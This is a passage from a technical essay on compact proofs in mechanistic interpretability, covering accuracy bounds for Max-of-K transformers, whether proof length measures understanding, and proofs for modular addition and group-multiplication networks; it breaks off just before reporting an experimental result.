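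Bounding the leftover without multiplying it out is the hard part. A standard method uses the fact that two entries in the same row of a matrix can differ by at most √2 σ, where σ is the matrix's largest singular value. Only differences within a row matter here, because adding the same amount to every attention score doesn't change the softmax, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the prediction.

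For the direct path, this method gives a vacuous accuracy bound of about 0.0000034, equivalent to about 57 sequences. These are presumably sequences that repeat one number four times, so the head has nothing else to attend to. Of the 64 such sequences, 57 repeat a number from 7 to 63, the range in which the OV circuit usually copies correctly.

Gross and colleagues got much better results from another piece of algebra, the max row-diff trick. Let a be a row of numbers and B a matrix. The difference between entries i and j of the product aB is

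Σ aₖ(Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ),

with one term for each row k of B. Each term is at most |aₖ| times the largest difference between any two entries in row k of B, and adding these limits gives a bound on the whole difference.

For example, let a = (2, −1) and let the rows of B be (3, 1) and (0, 4). The product is (6, −2), so the true difference is 8. The trick gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, which is exact. If the second row of B is instead (4, 0), the product is (2, 2) and the true difference is 0, but the trick still gives 8 because it doesn't account for terms canceling. This loss of accuracy comes in exchange for less computation. For a 64 × 32 matrix times a 32 × 64 matrix, full multiplication takes 131,072 multiplications, while the trick takes on the order of 4,096 operations.

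With this trick, the bound is 0.675 if the prover uses a low-rank approximation for the QK circuit, compared with 0.284 for the singular-value method. It is 0.633 if she uses one for the direct path and 0.610 if she uses one for both. The averages for the main types of proof, as Gross and colleagues report them, are:

| Proof | Growth in cost | FLOPs | Proven accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
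|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.702 ± 0.033 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.349 ± 0.080 |
| Low-rank QK circuit | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 0.675 ± 0.035 |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.633 ± 0.062 |
| Low-rank QK circuit and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.610 ± 0.060 |
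| Fully factored QK circuit | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.316 ± 0.037 |
| Fully factored QK circuit, low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 0.283 ± 0.036 |

The low-rank proofs weaken the bound without making the proof noticeably shorter. Every row below the cubic proof in the table still contains the term v²d, because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound the OV circuit and had to multiply it out in full each time. The networks are also small. With v = 64 and d = 32, replacing v²d by vd² for one circuit only halves that circuit's computation, and checking the decomposition takes some work too. The fully factored proofs, which never multiply the QK circuit's matrices together, give much weaker bounds because small errors in the separate matrices add up.

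There are 102 proof strategies, counting every variant. Two are the brute-force and cubic proofs. The other 100 combine one of ten ways of bounding the leftover attention scores with one of five ways of treating the direct path, with or without the mean+diff trick when adding everything together. All 102 give valid bounds, so a prover can keep the highest one for any particular network.

Some of the improvement in these bounds came from better algebra. Gross's earlier slides give a bound of 48.9–54.8% for a proof that uses low-rank approximations for both the QK circuit and the direct path. The later paper reports 63.5% for this type of proof. The network appears to be the same one, since the sizes of the leftover attention scores match.

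### Longer sequences

Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, 151 for each of four new settings, to see whether the proofs carry over to larger problems. All four settings use longer sequences, and only one also doubles the vocabulary, to 128. The table shows the average results. The true accuracy for the new settings is an estimate from a sample.

| Sequence length | Vocabulary | Possible sequences | True accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | FLOPs, cubic |
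|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2²⁴ | 0.9992 | 0.953 | 0.702 | 2²⁵ |
| 5 | 64 | 2³⁰ | 0.9990 | 0.941 | 0.705 | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁶⁰ | 0.9988 | 0.914 | 0.674 | 2²⁸ |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁷⁰ | 0.9972 | 0.882 | 0.622 | 2³¹ |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹²⁰ | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.561 | 2²⁹ |

Brute force is infeasible for sequences of 20 numbers, because there are 64²⁰ = 2¹²⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶. A computer that ran the network on a billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88% on average.

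The bounds get weaker as the sequences get longer, partly because the program credits a sequence only if every smaller number in it passes the check. Besides the largest and the last number, a sequence of four has up to two other numbers, and a sequence of 20 has up to 18. If 99% of the candidates pass, the program can credit 0.99² ≈ 98% of the shorter sequences but only 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 83% of the longer ones, even though the network may be right on nearly all of them.

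All of these networks have one layer and one head, so the experiment tests larger inputs, not more complicated networks. The compute for the cubic proof depends on length only through k², but on vocabulary size through v³. Going from four numbers to 20 multiplied its FLOPs by 16, while just doubling the vocabulary multiplied them by eight. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a typical size for a language model, v³ would be 1.25 × 10¹⁴ and v² only 2.5 × 10⁹. A sub-cubic proof would then take far less compute than a cubic one, which is a reason to work on such proofs even though their bounds on the small networks are so much weaker.

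## Whether proof length measures understanding

The 102 proof strategies for Max-of-4 all bound the same quantity, but they use different amounts of the interpretation. They therefore offer a test of whether proof length measures understanding. Gross and colleagues conclude, cautiously, that it does. Their conclusion combines four claims:

- A short proof of a good bound requires understanding of the network.
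- Understanding the network makes shorter proofs possible.
- A short proof teaches its readers something about the network.
- At a fixed length, a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound.

One of these claims could be true without the other. For example, if some general-purpose inequality gave a short proof and a good bound for any network, understanding might still help but would no longer be necessary.

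### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

To compare how much understanding each strategy uses, Gross and colleagues measured its unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behavior after granting the proof's structural assumptions. A proof that uses more of the interpretation should leave fewer free parameters.

They first divide the calculation into white boxes, whose structure the proof relies on, and black boxes, which the proof only evaluates. Each black box counts for as many dimensions as there are numbers in a full table of its outputs. For instance, a function that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two real numbers has 2 × 64 = 128 dimensions. The proof's total is the sum over its black boxes.

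The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box. It takes any of 64⁴ sequences and returns 64 logits, so its table has 64⁵ = 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of five tables joined by a softmax, and treats each table as a black box:

| Table | Size | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores, by number (QK circuit) | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
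| Attention scores, by position | 64 × 4 | 256 |
| Head's output, by number (OV circuit) | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Head's output, by position | 4 × 64 | 256 |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 12,800 |

This is 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two, which matches the figure Gross and colleagues report. The same rule reproduces their figures for sequences of 20 numbers, which are 64²¹ = 2¹²⁶ for brute force and still about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof.

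The count depends on what a proof uses, which can be much less than what its author knows. The network has 8,320 weights, so anyone who knows its architecture can describe its behavior exactly with 8,320 numbers. The cubic proof leaves more numbers than that "unexplained", because the count treats every entry in the five tables as free even though the tables are products of narrower matrices.

### How closely length follows the count

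Gross and colleagues plotted the FLOPs for each proof against its unexplained dimensionality and found what they call "a suggestive correlation". The main types of proof compare as follows, with FLOPs and dimensions rounded to powers of two:

| Proof | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank QK circuit | 2²² | 2¹² |
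| Low-rank QK circuit and direct path | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Fully factored QK circuit | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

Most of the pattern comes from the first two rows. The other rows are so close together that they provide little evidence about a trend, and some are in the wrong order. The low-rank QK proof leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the plain sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many FLOPs. Adding a low-rank treatment of the direct path uses more of the interpretation but increases the number of unexplained dimensions. Rounding may exaggerate both reversals. In the four settings with longer sequences, the low-rank QK proof and the plain sub-cubic proof round to the same number of FLOPs.

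Part of the correlation also follows from the definition of unexplained dimensionality, which Gross and colleagues describe as the degrees of freedom that a proof must check by enumeration. Checking each one takes at least one operation, so a proof cannot have more unexplained dimensions than operations. A very short proof will have few unexplained dimensions whether or not anyone understands the network.

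The definition does not guarantee the reverse, that a proof with a low count is short. Suppose a prover multiplies out the five tables and uses them to calculate the network's answer for each of the 16.8 million sequences. Her proof has the same 12,800 unexplained dimensions as the cubic proof, but it needs roughly 2³⁴ operations, hundreds of times as many as the cubic proof. The cubic proof is shorter because of the argument that mixtures of numbers need no separate check, and that argument doesn't affect the count. If the strategies had included hers, the correlation would have looked weaker.

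### Whether short proofs require understanding

A bound of 0% has a short proof that requires no understanding, so the claim has to be about short proofs with good bounds. Gross told Filan that finding reasonably sized proofs is "in some sense" "understanding-complete". The phrase seems to echo "NP-complete", a computer science term for problems where an efficient way of solving one would solve a whole class of others. On this view, anyone who could routinely find such proofs would also have the means to understand networks.

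The Max-of-K results are consistent with the claim that short proofs of good bounds need an interpretation of the network, but they cannot establish it. When Gross and colleagues made their proofs much shorter without using the interpretation, the bounds became vacuous, and using it recovered some of the lost accuracy. But the same people interpreted the network and designed the proof strategies, and they did so for only one task. The vacuous bounds show that these strategies need the interpretation. Showing that every short proof needs it would require proving a lower limit on the length of all possible proofs with a given bound.

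The results also suggest that the amount of understanding a proof uses has little to do with the amount of computation it saves. According to Gross, getting from brute force to a cubic proof takes only one fact about what the network has learned, which is that it gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The prover can treat everything else as error. Together with some general mathematics about attention, that fact shortens the proof by a factor of about four million on the reported FLOP counts. The sub-cubic proofs use much more of the interpretation, including how attention rises with the size of the number, but are only about 16 times shorter than the cubic proof. Someone judging by length alone would conclude that the first fact was nearly all there was to know.

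There is better evidence that understanding makes shorter proofs possible, because we can see where each proof uses it. For example, a prover can group the smaller numbers together because attention falls off quickly below the maximum. Conversely, Gross and colleagues could not bound the OV circuit without multiplying it out, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how it copies 64 different numbers through a much narrower set of dimensions. Gross told Filan that when he gets stuck shortening a proof, he regularly looks closer and finds something he had only thought he understood, such as why a network that does modular addition approximates an integral so well.

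This reading is hard to test because it fits almost any result. Researchers can attribute a successful short proof to understanding and a failed one to some gap in that understanding. A counterexample would be a network that people fully understand but can't write a short proof about. The Max-of-K networks may already be close to being one. Gross thinks researchers have found the main structure of these networks. He says the remaining gap may be subtle details about which coincidences among random-looking numbers keep the errors small.

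If those coincidences have an explanation, a weak bound correctly indicates that it is missing. But Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up. The bound is then weak because a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and it is little evidence of how well anyone understands the network. This matters a great deal for what proof length measures because, according to Gross, "essentially all" of the proof in Max-of-K and group multiplication deals with error terms.

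### Faithfulness at a fixed length

Gross and colleagues tested the link between faithfulness and tightness on the sub-cubic proofs that replace the QK circuit with a rank-one table. The faithfulness of this replacement varies between networks. They measured it by the ratio of the circuit's largest singular value to its second largest, because a higher ratio means that the rank-one table leaves out less. The ratio averages about 620 across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 130.

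For each class of proof, networks with higher ratios tended to have tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for the "svd" strategies, which use a singular value to limit the leftover attention scores. The best-fitting line for these is

b/s̄ = 0.00020 × (σ₁/σ₂) + 0.44, with R² = 0.41,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two singular values. R² is the share of the variation in tightness that the line accounts for, here 41%. The effect is small. If a network's ratio is one standard deviation higher, the line predicts an increase in tightness of 0.026. In the settings with longer sequences, R² ranges from 0.22 to 0.42.

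The "svd" strategies are also where we would expect the trend from the algebra alone. They bound the leftover scores by √2 times the largest singular value of the leftover table, which is essentially σ₂, so the test compares a bound with one of the numbers used to compute it. The test confirms that the proofs behave as intended and that a less faithful approximation loosens the bound even when the proof length stays the same. It is not independent evidence that more faithful approximations give tighter bounds in general.

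The test is also limited because it applies one explanation to many networks. To grade explanations, we would want to compare different explanations of the same network. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the later proofs on modular addition and group multiplication show that more detailed explanations give better bounds.

If we pool all the strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more of the interpretation have weaker bounds. Apart from brute force, the cubic proof uses the least of the interpretation, and it proves an accuracy of at least 0.953. The proof with a fully factored QK circuit uses far more and proves only 0.316. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, where a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. They explain it by comparing understanding to lossy compression, since using more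 of an explanation means replacing more of the network with approximations, and any imperfect approximation loses something. Tightness can therefore rank explanations only if the proofs are of similar length.

### What readers learn from a short proof

We can learn about the networks from some of the proofs. For example, replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row hardly changes the bound, which confirms that the last number makes little difference on that path.

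Gross and colleagues also describe a more systematic method of running many strategies on a network, seeing which gives the tightest bound, and asking what must be true of the network for that strategy to work best. For example, some strategies for bounding the direct path first subtract a component that all the tokens share. If subtracting it gives a better bound, the token embeddings must share a strong component that the unembedding doesn't filter out well. The same comparison on the QK circuit can reveal common structure in its matrices even after the prover removes the one or two largest components.

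These findings are modest. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no "qualitatively novel insights", which is unsurprising because they interpreted the network first and built the proofs on what they found. A better test would be a proof by a person or system that had not already shared its explanation of the network.

Such a proof might be short and still unreadable. The cubic proof's trace consists of about 33 million operations, which nobody will read. A person would instead read the certificate computation and the soundness argument, which tend to get longer as the trace gets shorter. The brute-force proof is the easiest to read, since both fit on a few lines, but it reveals the least about the network. The main function of the sub-cubic program takes 37 lines of dense pseudocode, and its soundness argument depends on a series of theorems about matrices.

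Work on ordinary mathematical proofs also suggests that length and readability are separate. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains language models to rewrite formal proofs, notes that shorter proofs are often easier to read and maintain, but it treats length as a proxy that does not establish what human maintainers would prefer. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) evaluates proofs by language models on several qualities, and it treats computational ease and cognitive simplicity as different qualities. Computational ease means avoiding enumeration, case checking and heavy calculation, which is close to how compact proofs stay short.

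Filan told Gross that he might read a compact proof about GPT-4, produced by a trained model, and feel unenlightened. Gross agreed that reading the proof might not be enough, but argued that having it would still be progress, because we would then know that a short explanation of the network exists. The remaining problem, he said, would be a "translation problem" between the language of mathematics and the language of the brain. He added that the proof might have to be very compact, and that it might help to separate the part about the idealized network from the part that matches it to the real one. He hopes that people fail to understand such explanations mainly because they are too long to hold in mind. The existing proofs don't test this, because people wrote them by hand.

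### Grading by exponent

Since length and tightness are separate scores, Filan suggested combining them by measuring the share of the area above the brute-force line that the best known proofs capture. Gross objected that much of that area is probably impossible for any proof to capture.

He preferred to grade the depth of an explanation by how the proof's length grows with the size of the problem. Brute force takes about as many operations as the number of parameters times the number of data points, because each data point needs a forward pass. The target is the number of parameters plus the number of data points, which is the number of operations needed to read everything once. For a network with a billion parameters and 20 billion data points, brute force would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations and the target about 2.1 × 10¹⁰, about a billion times fewer.

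An improvement that only halves a proof's length doesn't count under this grade. Clever algebra can still affect the grade without revealing anything new about the network. For example, the max row-diff trick reduces the computation needed to bound a circuit's leftover from v²d to vd. The grade also stops being informative once a proof reaches the target. At that point, Gross says, most of the work is in matching the explanation to the network, and there may still be more to understand about how the task is possible at all.

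In Max-of-K, the data are all possible sequences, so there is no dataset to read and the target is roughly the number of parameters, which grows as vd as the vocabulary grows. The sub-cubic proofs still have a v²d term, so they exceed the target by a factor of v. Gross says the proof for the modular addition network roughly meets the target for the part that performs the integration.

In early 2025, he judged that most existing interpretability work was not "even close". Researchers often explain how a small part of a network behaves on a small part of the data, and running such an explanation takes about as much compute as brute force on the same part. For language models, he guessed that one could safely merge inputs that differ only in, say, the capitalization of a word, but that almost any more complicated interpretation would make the bound useless.

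Gross thought two methods came closest to the target. One is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features trained on the activations of several layers at once. The other is attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. Both try to account for the whole network on the whole dataset. He was much more positive about using interpretability to discover how networks can do interesting things, which doesn't require ruling out every other behavior.

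### Proof length among other standards

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses several criteria from the philosophy of science to judge explanations in mechanistic interpretability. Its Explanatory Virtues Framework lists properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is accuracy, the probability of the observed data if the explanation is right. Another is being "hard to vary", which means that no small change to the explanation would improve the balance between its accuracy and complexity.

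Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to assess four methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders (which find features in the activations of a single layer), circuit analysis and compact proofs. Compact proofs do well. They treat the tightness of the bound as a test of accuracy and the computation needed to check it as a test of simplicity, so a good explanation improves the available trade-off between the two. They rate the method only moderately on whether it appeals to general laws about neural networks. Their assessment is not fully independent, because Jaburi contributed part of a proof to the Max-of-K work and co-authored the work on group multiplication.

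Equating little computation with simplicity is also questionable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define simplicity in three ways, none of which measures computation time: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. The choice of measure can matter in practice. In work they cite on sparse autoencoders, replacing a count of active features with description length gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary size. They conclude that interpretability still has no settled measure of simplicity.

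*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes "compositional description length", the sum of an objective term for describing how the network's parts fit together and a subjective term for interpreting what each part means. Faithfulness also depends on which errors matter to the person interpreting the network. Proof length has no subjective term, so it is easier for a machine to grade, but it doesn't measure how hard the explanation is for a person to understand.

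## Proofs for nonlinear layers: modular addition and group multiplication

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP. Their only nonlinearity is the softmax, which the proofs could mostly work around. ReLU is harder to work around, and Gross told Filan that nonlinearities seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress.

### Why ReLU brings the inputs back

A prover can multiply two matrices together once and use the product for every input, as with the five tables in Max-of-K. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what ReLU changes by counting matrix entries. A chain of k matrices, each m × m, multiplies out to a single matrix with m² entries. If there is a ReLU between each matrix and the next, the matrices can't be combined this way, and describing the chain takes all km² entries.

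A ReLU layer acts as a different matrix for different inputs, depending on which neurons are on, so without further insight a prover has to run the layer on each input separately. For n inputs, a layer with d_mlp neurons and vectors of width d_model, this takes on the order of n × d_mlp × d_model operations. Yip and colleagues aimed for d_mlp × d_model + n, which applies Gross's target of parameters plus data points to this layer. In the network they studied, the formulas give about 228 million operations for running every input and about 69,000 for the target.

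### Addition on a circle

The network is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. It has four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons. Its attention is fixed at ½ on each number, so the heads only average the two numbers' vectors. After training on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, it gets all 3,481 right.

By 2023, Neel Nanda et al. and Ziqian Zhong et al. had worked out most of what such networks do outside the MLP. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a clock, where addition is modulo 12, the numbers 3 and 5 are at 90° and 150°. The average of these two points lies in the direction of 120°, and doubling that angle gives 240°, or 8 o'clock, which is the correct sum. For 11 and 1, the average points to 0°, and doubling that still gives 0°, or 12 o'clock, which is also correct.

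The trained network uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/59, which the formulas below shorten to ka. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Averaging the points for a and b gives

cos(k(a − b)/2) × (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

The second factor is a direction at half the required angle, so the MLP has to double the angle. The logit for each candidate answer c is then proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza" algorithm and confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input. In the terms used here, that is a brute-force proof, and it doesn't explain how 512 ReLUs double an angle.

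### Each neuron as a box under a curve

Yip and colleagues found four regularities in the weights:

1. Nearly every neuron works at one frequency. For most neurons, that frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in what the neuron receives and more than 98% in what it sends on.
2. Each neuron has an input phase φ, an angle that fixes which sums it responds to. Apart from scale, its activation is ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)].
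3. Each neuron also has an output phase, which fixes which answers it favors. The output phase is almost exactly 2φ (R² > 0.99), so the neuron's effect on the logit of c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ).
4. The input phases are spread around the whole circle. For frequency 12, the average gap between neighbors is 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons.

Adding up the neurons for one frequency, and leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, gives

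Σ wᵢ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] cos(kc + 2φᵢ),

where wᵢ combines the sizes of neuron i's input and output weights. Now imagine plotting the expression after wᵢ as a curve, with φ running from −π to π. Neuron i is a box whose height is the curve's value at φᵢ and whose width is wᵢ. The sum is the total area of the boxes (counting boxes below the axis as negative), so it approximates the area under the curve:

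∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is the logit the network needs. The MLP therefore doubles the angle by numerical integration, which estimates an area by adding up thin rectangles.

### How the inputs drop out

The integral is useful for a proof because its nonlinear part can be written without the inputs. Substituting θ = φ + k(a + b)/2 turns the ReLU term into ReLU(cos θ), which contains neither a nor b, and the other term into cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). The limits of the integral also shift, but its value stays the same because it still covers one full circle.

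We can expand the second term into a part with cos 2θ and a part with sin 2θ. The sine part cancels, since its value at θ is the negative of its value at −θ. What remains is

cos(k(a + b − c)) × ∫ ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ dθ,

and the integral is now just a number, ⅔. Changing the inputs only rotates the pattern of activity around the circle of neurons, so a prover who has dealt with the ReLUs for one input has dealt with them for all inputs.

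### The linear-time bound

A real network has a limited number of boxes, so the proof must bound the difference between their total area and the true integral. The slope of the curve is never steeper than 2 for any a, b and c, so at a distance x from φᵢ the curve differs from the height of box i by at most 2x. The certificate computation adds up this maximum error over all the boxes, then adds a term for neurons whose output phase isn't exactly double their input phase. None of these steps depends on the inputs, so one pass through the 512 neurons replaces about 1.8 million evaluations of a neuron on a pair of numbers.

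Yip and colleagues apply this only to the |x|/2 part of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear, so a prover can store its effect in a table. They divide the error by the average size of the integral to get a relative error. A relative error of 1 is no better than claiming that the MLP outputs zero, so only a bound below 1 is useful.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error (brute force) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
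| Proven bound on relative error (linear time) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are informative, but they are 11 to 16 times the actual error. One reason is that boxes laid end to end don't sit exactly over their own phases. The proof assumes the steepest possible slope for each misplaced box and that no two errors cancel. If the 116 boxes for frequency 12 were equally wide and perfectly centered, the same method would give a bound of at most about 0.2. In the real network, a crowded stretch of the circle partly compensates for a sparse stretch next to it, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate this effect efficiently. They take the looseness of the bounds as a sign that they don't completely understand the integration. The looseness may also be partly due to luck, since the gaps between phases have a standard deviation of 0.049, nearly as large as their mean, which is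 about what we would expect if the phases were scattered at random.

The result holds up fairly well in other networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks in total, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency for input and output. These 100 networks have 358 circles between them. On 295 of the circles, the actual errors were all small, and the median bound was 47% of the bound from assuming an output of zero.

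However, the theorem covers only the main part of what the MLP does, so it does not yet prove that the network adds correctly. It neglects smaller terms, including the MLP's bias, the weaker frequencies in each neuron, and the path by which the second number bypasses the attention heads. A bound on accuracy would have to include all of these terms.

### A finding about the network itself

The Max-of-K proofs produced no new insight into their networks, but analyzing the MLP did. The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle. On a clock face, for example, the average of 3 and 9 is the center, which has no direction to double. The factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| in the algorithm's formula for the logits is then close to zero, so the correct answer's logit is barely higher than the others. A formula without this factor fits the network's logits better (R² of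 0.98, against 0.86 with it), although we would expect the factor to appear in them.

Yip and colleagues found the explanation in the neurons' second-strongest frequency, which is almost always double the main one. It adds a contribution proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)). When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(k(a − b)) is close to −1, so the contribution favors the right answer most strongly where the main mechanism is weakest. The pizza formula fits the |x|/2 part of the ReLUs alone with an R² of 0.99.

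### From clock arithmetic to shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. One element leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and when we combine more than two elements, it doesn't matter which neighboring pair we combine first.

Shuffles of a row of cards also form a group. Take the cards A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. The result depends on the order, unlike in addition.

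In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on the group S₅, which consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Given two shuffles x and y, a network has to name xy, the single shuffle that has the same effect as carrying out both. There are 14,400 such pairs. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y. The task was a good test for compact proofs because two teams had already given conflicting explanations of such networks.

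### Representations against cosets

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that the networks use representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. In modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, since rotating by the angle for a and then the angle for b is the same as rotating by the angle for a + b. In their account, the network stores ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in the hidden layer, and gives the highest logit to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. They did not explain how ReLUs multiply matrices.

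In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture and found no sign of this matrix multiplication, except in one simple case where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed that most neurons receive only a few distinct values, and that these values correspond to cosets. The shuffles that leave the last card in place form a subgroup, because doing one after another also leaves it in place. Its cosets are sets like "all shuffles that move the first card to the last place".

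A neuron can detect such a set by cancellation. Suppose it tracks whether the first card ends up last. The shuffle carried out first moves that card to one of five places, and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the place. The other shuffle moves the card in one of those places to last place, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The contributions add to zero only if the places match, in which case the first card ends up last. ReLU discards negative sums, but another neuron with the signs reversed can catch them. An active neuron means the card did not end up last, so the network raises the logits of all shuffles that put it elsewhere. There are 25 combinations of card and final place, which are enough to identify any shuffle.

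Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for representations was also consistent with cosets. They supported their own account with experiments on the network, but concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### An explanation that includes both

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described real properties of single neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. Their explanation starts from a ρ-set, a small set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute among themselves. For shuffles of four cards, for example, the four vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle rotates or reflects the tetrahedron, permuting its corners. For five cards, the simplest set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

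In the ideal case, there is one neuron for every pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, so five vectors need 25 neurons. All of them share one more vector, a. Together they give the shuffle z the logit

−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′],

where the sum covers all pairs. Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only permute the vectors, we can relabel b and b′ without changing the total, much as we can number the seats at a round table from a different chair. The sum becomes

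−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)].

This is the same step as measuring the angle from a different starting point in modular addition, and it also removes the inputs from the ReLU. The logit now depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the shuffle that changes nothing exactly when z = xy. In that case, the dot product bᵀb′ is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but the ReLU is then zero, so the largest amounts that the formula would subtract from the right answer's logit are zero. For the five-vector set, Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer always gets the highest logit.

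The explanation also shows why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of S₅ much more often than the other, a question the earlier work left open. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rarer one, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rarer one.

### What each explanation could prove

Wu and colleagues turned both the coset explanation and their own into certificate computations. The program for ρ-sets takes the network's weights along with labels that assign each neuron to a representation and a pair of vectors. It then works as follows:

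1. Check that the labels describe complete ρ-sets with a constant a, and build an idealized network from them.
2. Run the idealized network on one pair of shuffles to find how far the right answer leads. By symmetry, the lead is the same for every pair.
3. For each pair, bound how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs where the lead is larger than this difference.

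Since false labels can't make the bound invalid, Wu and colleagues could generate labels several times for each network and keep whichever gave the best bound. As usual, they did not count the time this took.

| Proof | Growth in cost | Mean proven accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | mN³ | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | mN² | 0% | not given |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | mN² | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
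| ρ-sets, the 55 networks that fit | mN² | 91.7% | not given separately |

Here m is the number of neurons and N is the number of shuffles. Going by the formulas, the saving should be a factor of N = 120, but the measured saving is only a factor of three, presumably because the program's fixed overhead is large for such a small problem. Symmetry removes the need to go through every input for the idealized network, but to compare that network with the real one in step 3, the program still calculates the neurons' activations for all 14,400 pairs. It only avoids calculating 120 logits for each pair.

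The bound averages 50.4%, but it is at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks depart from the explanation in one of two ways. Some don't use the same a for every neuron, and these tend to have higher loss and larger weights, as if training had got stuck at a poor solution. Others lack neurons for some pairs of vectors, and may be approximating the full sum by something like the integral in modular addition. In total, 45 networks have one or both defects, and the averages in the table imply that almost none of these gets a bound above zero, although they combine shuffles as accurately as the rest.

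This pattern is not a fully independent test, because the program checks for these same properties before it relies on the symmetry. It was still useful, because all 100 networks have the properties reported in the earlier papers, and only the failed proofs showed that they don't all work the same way.

The explanation fits a smaller share of networks on other groups. It did not fit 48% of networks on S₄ (the shuffles of four cards) or 78% of those on A₅ (a group of 60 shuffles). Wu and colleagues still proved useful accuracy bounds for some networks on both groups. They also tried to adapt the S₅ proofs to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its answers, but got no meaningful bounds.

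### Proofs and experiments as judges

The proofs favor ρ-sets over cosets much more clearly than experiments on the networks had done. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset account by altering trained networks in ways that should either break the mechanism or leave it intact, and the results matched their predictions. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so the networks cannot be using cosets. The results were nearly the same:

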